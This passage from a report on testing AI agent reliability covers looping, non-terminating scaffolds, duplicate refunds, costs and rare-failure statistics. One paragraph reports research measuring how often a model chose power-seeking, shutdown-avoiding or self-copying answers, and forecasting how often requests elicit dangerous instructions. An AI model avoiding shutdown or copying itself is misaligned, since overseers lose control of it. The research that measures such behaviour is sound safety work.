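This does not show that loops cause failures. Difficult tasks take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to loop, and the agent is also more likely to fail them for other reasons. Loops are more common late in long runs. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, 4.1% of the first five steps were loops, compared with 42.8% of steps 16 to 20.

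A better test is to prevent the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of preventing loops with Qwen3-8B, all with summaries after 4,096 tokens.

| Change to the agent | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Refuse to run repeated calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Remind the model when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
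| End the run when it is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
| Retrain the model (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

Refusing repeated calls removed most of the loops but had almost no effect on success. The scaffold answered each repeated call with the earlier result and a warning, but the model still proposed repeat calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% when nothing blocked them. Such a blocker therefore saves the cost of running the tool again, but not the cost of running the model.

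The reminder could not have lowered the loop rate much even if it had worked well, because a run counts as looping from its first repeat and the reminder comes only after the agent has got stuck. The number of steps is a fairer measure, and the reminder barely changed it. Ending the run saved about two steps per task, but the share of tasks solved fell by 3.4 percentage points. That is about ten tasks out of 300, so the drop could be chance.

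Retraining worked much better. DeLoop, the paper's method, takes its training examples from the agent's own runs and needs no human labels. It pairs each looping call with the first later call that breaks the loop, then trains the model to make the loop-breaking call more likely, relative to the looping one, in the same situation. Chen and colleagues used 8,000 such pairs for Qwen3-8B. The retrained model looped in 6.1% of runs and took less than a third as many steps, but solved about the same number of tasks. Retraining helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, cutting its loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

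So the small model seems to have failed mostly for reasons other than looping, while loops may have prevented the larger one from succeeding in some runs. The effect on the larger model is uncertain because the training changed more than the loops. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the retrained version chose to finish the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, so part of any gain may come from answering sooner. The benefit also varied between environments. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider set of examples still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%, and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

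### Programs that let the model decide when to stop

In the simplest scaffolds, the agent's cycle of model calls and tool calls ends only when the model stops requesting tools.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, give an example from bisheng, an open-source project for building applications on language models. Part of its code calls a model that can search the web. As long as the model's reply is marked as a tool request, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of searches or the time. The code contains an instruction to stop, but it ends only the inner loop that processes the requests in one reply, and the outer loop continues. The model will usually stop searching after a few rounds, so the fault may go unnoticed for a long time.

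A customer-service assistant published by NVIDIA had a similar fault. When the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on attempts. Each failure made the conversation longer and the next attempt more expensive.

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-Scan, that checks a program's code for such faults without running it. It flagged 74 possible faults in 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents with no cap on the number of turns (14).

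The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined. This is not the rate at which agents fail to stop in use, because the researchers did not measure how often the faults cause that, and many may never do so. The projects were open-source Python programs with at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and they may be better or worse built than the products a retailer would buy. The figure may also be too low, because IAL-Scan looks for missing limits and does not count an agent that runs for hours within a very high limit and achieves nothing.

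Most popular toolkits for building agents provide a limit on steps or turns, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave it out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. Suppose the refund agent may take at most 20 steps, and a second program restarts it whenever a checker rejects its reply. Each attempt ends within 20 steps, but the number of attempts has no limit. The agent could keep running indefinitely even if the seller truthfully told the retailer that it has a step limit.

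An agent can also fail to stop after it has finished. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that analyses DNA data in 16 stages, using a medium-sized open model with a limit of 200 tool calls per stage. Over 16 runs, the agent used all 200 calls in six stages even though the required files were already complete. In nine other stages, the model reported failure even though it had produced valid files. In both cases, a separate program inspected the files and let the work continue.

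The refund agent's scaffold can check the payment record to see whether the money has gone out, so it doesn't need to rely on the model's own report. The check still has to be thorough. When Guo and colleagues planted 87 faults in the files, their program caught only 39.

### How one refund becomes two

A duplicate payment does not require a confused model. It can happen as follows:

1. The agent asks the payment service to refund $40 for the broken lamp.
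2. The service sends the money and creates a receipt.
3. The connection fails before the reply arrives, and the agent's tool returns a timeout error.
4. The agent takes the error to mean that the payment failed, and sends the same request again.
5. The service treats this as a new refund, sends another $40 and returns a second receipt.

The agent cannot tell whether the network lost its request or the reply. If the network lost the request, retrying is right, and an agent that never retried would leave some customers unpaid. The trace shows an error, a sensible retry and one receipt.

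If the network loses one reply in 1,000 after the money has gone out, and the agent always tries again, 50,000 refunds a month will lead to about 50 duplicates. That is as many as the worse agent in the earlier example made, even though the model has made no unusual choice here. A demonstration on a working network would never show these duplicates, but a test can if it includes *fault injection*, which means making tools fail on purpose.

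An agent may also pay a refund twice because it has lost the record of the first payment. If the scaffold summarises a long conversation and leaves out the refund, the agent may conclude that it still has to pay. The tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiment were programming puzzles without payments, so the 48.8% figure does not apply to refunds, but the same thing could happen with them.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, which comes from ordinary payment software. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. When the payment service first receives a key, it sends the money and stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and sends no more money. In the example, the agent would get the first receipt at step 5, and the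 customer would have $40.

The key can also make a repetition easier to find. If the first receipt arrives but the agent loses the record and sends the request again, both requests return the same receipt. A program that looks for identical calls with identical results will detect the repeat. It will still miss the retry in the example, where the first request returned a timeout error and the second returned a receipt.

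This works only if both requests carry the same key, so the model should not generate the key itself. If it writes a new key for each call, the second refund will count as a new one. The scaffold can instead build the key from facts that stay the same, such as the order number, the item and the return number. A key that includes the time of the request would give no protection. A key made from the order number alone would block valid refunds, because a customer who returned a second lamp from the same order would get the old receipt and no money.

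Idempotency keys also require support from the receiving system, which may delete old keys, so a retry some weeks later could be processed as a new request. They also work only within one system. If the card refund times out and the agent gives the customer store credit instead, the payment service and the credit system each receive a single valid request.

Checking the payment history before every refund helps prevent duplicate refunds, but not if the first payment is still being processed or two copies of the agent check at the same moment. The retailer could add a rule to its order database that total refunds for an item, in money or credit, cannot exceed the price paid. The database would then reject the second refund even if the agent's check missed the first.

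An agent that sends emails, opens support tickets or orders stock can repeat those actions, just as it can repeat refunds. Hou and colleagues include repeated external side effects among the dangers of unlimited loops. An email cannot be recalled, so a key or a similar check has to catch a duplicate before it goes out.

### What a long run costs

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold normally sends it the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 6,000 at the third. After *n* steps it has read

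2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens.

An agent reads 0.42 million tokens in a 20-step run and 40.2 million in a 200-step run, so ten times as many steps require it to read about 96 times as many tokens.

Many providers give a large discount for text that the model has recently processed, which they keep in a cache. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, a study of agents that get stuck, list the prices of the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as $0.30 per million tokens for new text and $0.006 for cached text. Leaving aside the charge for what the model writes, the two runs would cost:

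| | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 0.42 million | 40.2 million |
| Cost without caching | $0.13 | $12.06 |
| Cost with full caching | $0.014 | $0.36 |

Caching makes the long run far cheaper, but that run still costs about 25 times as much as the short one. Without caching, if one refund in 1,000 took 200 steps and the rest took 20, those 50 long runs would make up about 9% of the retailer's monthly bill for reading.

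Summaries also limit how many tokens an agent reads. If the scaffold never let the history exceed 40,000 tokens, a run of 200 steps would read at most about 7.6 million. But Chen and colleagues found that summaries make loops more common, and the extra steps would offset some of that reduction.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case with a much larger bill, taken from a report by Google's security company Mandiant. No attacker was involved. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other programs in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

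Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, cites the same Google Cloud and Mandiant report and gives more detail. The agent was looking for discrepancies in a financial company's ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct it. The agent also had permission to write directly to the billing databases, so the formatting problem affected live transactions.

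Both accounts come from the same source, so they do not confirm each other. The company is anonymous, and Google sells security services to businesses worried about such incidents. The case shows that a bill of this size is possible, but not how common such bills are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of incidents from another security vendor, also lists runaway bills and cloud charges from endless loops.

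The figures come to more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. A model usually needs longer than a quarter of a second to choose an action, so the agent was probably making many calls at once, or one of its tools was retrying by itself. A limit on the agent's own steps might not have counted those calls.

### Limits, prompts and repeat detectors

A step limit that covers the outermost loop will end any run, but it will also end long runs that would have succeeded. In the coding tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the median run took 33 steps with one model and 166 with another. A limit of 100 steps would have been generous for the first model but would have cut off more than half of the second model's runs. A seller that changes the model therefore needs to check the limit again. The limit could also stop the refund agent after the payment but before the reply. The customer may then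 write again, and the agent has to find out in its next run that the money has already been sent.

Spending limits deal with cost more directly. Churchill recommends checking a limit before each paid call, because by the time anyone reads a billing dashboard, the money has gone. At $3.33 a call, a limit of $100 would have stopped the accounting agent after 30 calls. The retailer would need one limit for each run and another for all runs together, since a faulty program might start thousands of cheap runs. Unusually high legitimate demand can also trigger the overall limit. After Christmas, valid refund requests might use up the month's budget by the twentieth, and the agent would then stop serving customers. Neither limit would prevent a duplicate refund, which takes only one extra call.

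A gentler method is to tell the model to stop. When the scaffold in Guo and colleagues' DNA agent detected repeated identical calls, it told the model to stop using tools and write its final summary. This ended 12 of the 14 loops it detected, although four of those 12 stages still failed. The other two loops continued until they reached the 200-call limit. Chen and colleagues' reminder hardly shortened their agent's runs. Guo and colleagues' prompt may have worked better because it asked for a final summary rather than another attempt, but 14 cases are too few to be sure. A model can ignore a prompt, so a scaffold that uses one still needs a fixed limit.

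Repeat detectors can act earlier than limits, but some repetition is harmless or useful. An agent waiting for a parcel may check its status five times and get the same answer until the parcel arrives. Detectors that also count near-repeats raise more false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that calls that nearly repeat an earlier one, for example with a slightly different argument, were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, probably because the agent was exploring. Waiting for more repeats can reduce false alarms. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that classes it as stuck when the same action has produced the same result four times in a row.

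Yu and colleagues report figures that let us calculate the false alarms. They tested Jev, a fast and cheap model that picks an action from a list without reasoning about it, on 334 tasks in three text games, one about household chores, one about finding places on a map and one about cooking. They counted an action as a repetition from the third time it was taken in the same observed situation.

| | Failed | Succeeded |
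|---|---|---|
| Runs with repetition | 135 | 24 |
| Runs without repetition | 2 | 173 |

Repetition is a very good warning sign, since it appeared in all but two of the failures. But a scaffold that ended every run at the first repetition would also have cut off 24 of the 197 successful runs, or 12%. The signal would probably be weaker for a refund agent, because most of the failed games ran to the limit of 100 actions, which left plenty of time for repetition to appear.

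Yu and colleagues therefore used the detector to bring in a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which took over for two actions whenever Jev proposed the same action a third time. On the map tasks, Jev alone succeeded 39% of the time. Blocking the repeated action and taking Jev's next choice raised this to 62%, and help from GPT-6 Astra raised it to 100%. Blocking helped more here than in Chen and colleagues' test, probably because Jev had to take a different action instead of asking again. The retailer could have a person take over instead of a stronger model. A false alarm would then take a few minutes of staff time instead of causing a lost refund.

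Stepping in after an agent repeats itself is too late if its first mistake can't be undone. In the cooking game, a wrong action can destroy an ingredient that the recipe needs. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision, but only 83 when it stepped in after Jev had repeated itself. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. A detector that triggers on the third identical refund would let the first two through, so a safeguard has to be in place before the agent sends any money.

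## How many runs does it take to find a rare failure?

A refund agent that pays twice in one run out of 1,000 makes about 50 duplicate payments in a month of 50,000 requests. If a retailer first tries it on 100 requests, there is a 90% chance that no duplicate payment will appear (0.999¹⁰⁰), so the trial would probably not distinguish this agent from one that never pays twice.

### What a clean test can rule out

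Let *p* be the probability that a run fails. If runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent completes all *n* runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is the rate above which it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Once *n* reaches about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

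| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound | Approximation (3/*n*) | Duplicate payments a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few runs | 47,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 50 |

One successful demonstration, even one that wasn't chosen for its success, rules out only an agent that fails more than 95% of the time. To show that the agent makes at most one duplicate payment every two months, the retailer would need about 300,000 runs without a duplicate payment, which is six months of requests.

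An agent's true failure rate may be far below a bound of 1%, since an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs would also nearly always pass a 300-run test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a paper on self-driving cars, that this kind of confidence describes how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass. The 95% figure is therefore not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the buyer knew before the test.

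If the agent fails during the test, the retailer needs more runs to support the same claim. The probability of at most *k* failures in *n* runs is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for every *i* from 0 to *k*. The table gives the smallest *n* that brings this probability below 5% when *p* is 1%. It also shows how often an agent that fails in only 0.1% of runs would pass each test.

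| Failures seen | Runs needed to support "below 1%" | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| No more than 1 | 473 | 92% |
| No more than 2 | 628 | 97% |

The shortest test rejects the good agent about a quarter of the time. The longest test is fairer to the seller because it rejects the good agent less often, and a bad agent is no more likely to pass it.

The retailer has to choose one of these tests in advance. Suppose it instead starts with 299 runs, extending the test to 473 if the agent fails once and to 628 if it fails again. An agent that really fails in 1% of runs then has about a 9% chance of passing at some point, instead of 5%.

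Testing in stages is still sensible if the calculation takes the stages into account. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with controllers for simulated robots, recommends adding runs only while the early results still make a pass feasible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which deals with ordinary software, uses a confidence bound that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. Using this bound raises the number of runs by only a small factor.

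### When the bound does not apply

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, the test requests resemble real ones, the agent does not change and the grader detects every failure.

Runs are not independent if the retailer repeats a small number of requests. Suppose it runs 30 requests ten times each. An agent that handles one of them correctly the first time will probably do so again, so the next nine runs add less information than nine new requests would. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 for the erratic agent described earlier and 1 for the predictable one, can correct for this. With *m* runs of each request and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent runs that carry the same information is roughly

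total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

If the correlation is 0.78, the 300 runs are only as informative as 300 / 8.02, or about 37, independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 1% to about 8%.

A correlation of 0.78 is high but realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. The correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. It was only 0.077 in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that an agent stores for itself, with ten runs on each of 36 facts. Those 360 runs therefore gave about as much information as 213 independent ones.

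*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that the formula is an approximation for variance and gives only a rough answer when used in a bound. A test without failures also contains no information about how failures cluster, and the correlation for ordinary success may not apply to duplicate payments. A lost network reply can affect any request, so repeated runs of the same request are almost independent tests for that cause. But if the agent pays twice only on orders paid with two cards, ten runs of a one-card order reveal no more about that failure than one run does.

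The simplest solution is to run 300 different requests once each. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of 400 runs, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. This assumes that results differ much more between questions than between repeated runs of the same question. Repeating requests is still useful for measuring consistency.

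Testers also have to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines a published safety disclosure in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a failure. This supports a failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive responses, however, and the disclosure does not give the number of failed responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. In one flagged case, about half of the sampled responses were affected.

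Even a very long test can miss a failure if its requests don't resemble real ones. Suppose two-card orders make up 1% of real requests, and the agent pays twice on one in ten of them. It would then make a duplicate payment on about one in 1,000 real requests, but if the test set has no two-card orders, the retailer could run 3,000 or 30,000 requests without seeing one.

The number of failures also depends on how many customers try to cause them. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating rare failures, lets the tester vary the share of users who try to make a model misbehave. If one customer in 1,000 tries to trick the refund agent into a second payment and one in ten of them succeeds, the agent makes five extra payments a month. If word spreads and one customer in 100 tries it, the same agent makes 50 extra payments a month.

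When the agent changes, old runs lose some of their value as evidence. If the test finds a duplicate payment, and the seller corrects the fault and successfully reruns the request, that shows the correction works in one case. The correction may also have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that only a long period of operation without failure can give confidence that it has not. The cautious approach is to start counting runs again from zero.

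If the grader misses half of the duplicate payments, the bound doubles, and 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is likely below 2%. The program that checked the DNA agent's files caught 39 of 87 faults, and a grader that weak would raise the bound to about 2.2%. A grader for refunds should check the payment record, then check it again some days later in case another run has paid the same claim.

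### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers had the same problem when aircraft began to rely on software for critical functions. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a reasonable aim, since it meant about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They argued that no feasible test could show that complex software met the requirement.

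Their argument starts with an observer who has no reason to trust or distrust the software except its record. If it has run for a time *t* without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a billion hours without a failure give only even odds of another billion without one. For the retailer, 3,000 clean runs would give about a 6% chance of getting through the next 50,000 requests without a duplicate payment. Even odds of a month without one would require 50,000 clean test runs. The result depends partly on how one represents complete ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a different choice would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

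Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

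The two NASA researchers also considered whether testers could correct each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They applied a simple trend to data from six programs. By that trend, one program would reach the required reliability only after testers removed 23 faults, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

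In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

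*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock also accepted that a few million miles could establish crash rates. Whether crash rates are enough to judge safety depends on how often a crash leads to a death. Bishop expected seat belts and air bags to protect passengers as before, but self-driving cars might crash in different ways from human drivers.

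The retailer can use the same idea by counting the times another system blocked a second payment. These blocked payments are more common than duplicates that get through, and they cost nothing.

The retailer's problem is also much easier than certifying an airliner. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing is feasible for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process test inputs quickly, and the retailer can run thousands of copies of its agent at once. At the model prices used earlier, the text read by the model over 300,000 runs of 20 steps would cost between about $4,000 and $38,000. Finding 300,000 realistic requests and checking every result is harder. A log of old messages contains the customers' opening words, but not their answers to the new agent's questions.

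### Prior evidence and built-in limits

Buyers usually know something about an agent before they test it. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for combining test results with a limited belief that the buyer can justify. Suppose the retailer has good reason to be 80% sure that the agent pays twice in no more than one run in 100,000. The method then assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief, in which a good agent is hardest to tell from a bad one. A good agent would only just meet the target of one in 100,000, and a bad one would fail only slightly more often than one run in 1,000.

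Under these assumptions, the retailer can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 after about 1,570 runs without a failure. The standard calculation requires 2,995. If the retailer starts only 50% sure, it needs about 2,970 runs, only about 25 fewer than the standard calculation. Unlike the retailer's 95%, the 95% in the standard calculation is not the probability that the agent is reliable.

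One possible source for the 80% is the seller's record with other customers. If an observer knows only that a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is 83% after four successes. But confirming that four other retailers each had fewer than one duplicate in 100,000 would take a great many runs, and those retailers might have different payment systems. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

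Another approach is to require less of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating the functions that matter most for safety in separate, simple systems. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower risk must add other protection.

The retailer's rule that total refunds cannot exceed the price paid is a limit of this kind. A programmer can test it without a language model by sending the database 3,000 duplicate refund requests, which takes a few minutes. If the database rejects them all, that supports the claim that the rule fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the agent attempts a duplicate refund in one run out of 1,000, one would then go through in fewer than one run in a million, as long as the agent and the rule fail independently.

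The agent and the database rule may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than expected by chance, because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Similarly, an order split across two accounts might both confuse the agent and fall outside the database rule.

A safeguard that provably covers most requests can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that it would take about three billion clean runs to show by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion. Its method first proves that the program is safe on some possible inputs, then samples only the rest. If the remaining inputs make up a share *w* of use and the program fails on them at a rate *r*, the overall failure rate is *w* × *r*.

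For example, suppose the retailer can prove that the payment system makes duplicates impossible on 99% of requests. To keep the overall rate below one in 100,000, the agent has to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining 1%. Showing this takes about 3,000 clean runs on those requests, instead of 300,000 on all of them. However, the proof has to describe the system as installed, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the formal description used in a proof may differ from the real product.

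### Failure rates under stress

Fault injection can save a tester many runs. If duplicate payments occur when the payment service times out, the retailer can force a timeout in every run. If the agent then pays twice in 20% of runs, about 380 runs would be enough to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value. Estimating a rate of one in 1,000 with the same precision, without forcing timeouts, would take about 96,000 runs.

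In use, the retailer would see a rate lower than 20%, because most real payments do not time out. If one request in 200 times out, the agent makes one duplicate payment in 1,000 runs, or 50 a month. If one request in 20,000 times out, it makes one every two months. The stress test does not measure how often timeouts happen, so the retailer needs to look that up in its payment logs.

Even with that frequency, the calculation covers only duplicates caused by timeouts. The forced timeouts also have to resemble real ones. A real timeout may occur when the whole system is slow and the customer has already written a second message. If the test leaves out these conditions, the 20% may be too low.

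Engineers can often test a bridge or a machine part under excessive load and infer that it will be safe under normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this inference does not work for software, which usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of one thing. They therefore regard stress testing mainly as a way of finding faults. This is still useful to a buyer, because 30 forced timeouts could reveal a missing safeguard that 3,000 ordinary runs might not.

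### Correcting for a harder test

*Importance sampling* turns results from a difficult test into an estimate for normal use. The tester makes dangerous cases more common, then weights each result by its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test.

In the example of the two-card orders, the retailer might run 1,000 requests, half of them for two-card orders. Such orders make up 1% of real requests and 50% of the test, so each counts for 0.01 / 0.50, or 0.02. Each of the other requests counts for 0.99 / 0.50, or 1.98. If the agent pays twice on 50 of the two-card orders and on none of the others, the raw failure rate is 5%, but the estimate for normal use is

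50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

A single duplicate payment on an ordinary order would add almost 0.2 percentage points, tripling the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this weakness in tests of language models. If the altered test rarely produces some kinds of failure that occur in normal use, the few examples it does produce get very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable. If it produces none of them, the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

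Another method breaks a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose the refund agent skips the payment history check in 2% of runs and pays twice in 5% of the runs that skip it. Together these produce one duplicate in 1,000 runs. The retailer could make 1,000 ordinary runs, save the state of the agent and the test database whenever the agent skips the check, and then start another 1,000 runs from those saved states. It would expect about 20 skipped checks and 50 duplicates, whereas 2,000 ordinary runs would contain about two duplicates. The 50 duplicates would not be independent, because they would come from only about 20 starting points. The method would also miss duplicates that occur after a proper check.

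Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related method for text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. While a model writes many answers, their program periodically shifts computing effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure. It estimates that likelihood from the model's internal activity, which customers usually cannot see when they use a model over the internet. The method estimated rare failures more efficiently and reliably than ordinary sampling, but the experiments tested language models, not complete agents with tools.

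Better sampling matters most for very low rates. According to *SCARCE*, estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million ordinary runs. However, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

The methods above need examples of the failure or a good idea of what causes it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolated from the requests most likely to cause it. They measured each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request may look safe in one attempt and still have a 1% chance of going wrong.

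The largest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually risky request. Jones and colleagues described this rise using *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) often falls by about the same factor each time *n* increases tenfold. Their method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

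Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 requests 100 times each and finds that one request in 100 has at least a 1% chance of a duplicate payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. The natural logarithms of these chances, without their minus signs, are 4.61 and 3.00, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies the value by 0.65. Multiplying by 0.65 again for the next tenfold increase gives 1.95, which corresponds to a 14% chance for the riskiest request in 10,000. For the riskiest request in a month of 50,000, the forecast is about 24%.

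Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. For a safety test, the difference in how often the forecasts were too low may matter more than the difference in average error, because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

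Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one particular dangerous sentence. This takes only a single pass through the model, but it is unrealistic because a model can express the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each of 10,000 requests. The forecasts still worked fairly well and were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would have more than a 50% chance of success.

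In the tests of "actions", Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under different standing instructions. These tests were further from an agent's work because the model only chose answers and did not carry out any action. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that the model might behave differently in more open-ended situations.

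The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of requests, by at most a factor of 1,000, and did not test what happens when customers change their behaviour. The trend can be extrapolated further, but nobody has checked whether it holds for billions of requests.

For the refund agent, the method would take 100,000 runs, with each of 1,000 requests run 100 times. If none of them produced a duplicate payment, the retailer would have no trend to extend. The forecast would also be of little use for failures that are equally likely on every request, such as lost network replies, because no request would be riskier than the rest.

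Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on requests that seem unlikely to be among the riskiest. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) similarly uses the first few results to decide which prompts to test further. This can uncover more failures for the same money, but the share of test runs that fail will then be higher than in normal use.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) sets limits on the probability that an AI agent will complete a multi-step task within a fixed number of attempts, with dangerous abilities in mind. The limits hold only under the assumptions stated with the results. The paper also applies them to a published evaluation, but only as a conditional calculation, and it makes no claim about the systems tested.

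## How should an evaluation of a deployed agent be designed?

A test with more runs can find rarer failures, but no number of runs will reveal a failure whose trigger never occurs in the test. If every tool works throughout 3,000 test refunds, the test can't show whether the agent would pay twice after a tool's reply is lost. Even if the test included lost replies, a grader that reads only the agent's closing message would miss the second payment.

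Official guidance on designing such tests is new and mostly in draft. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In August NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own evaluations.

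Advice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI testing bodies, does not cover agent tests, although many of its practices apply to them. For agent reliability and scaffold design, it refers readers to AI 800-2, to a protocol from the research organisation METR, and to the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on safety practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics. They published the final version of their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

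| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
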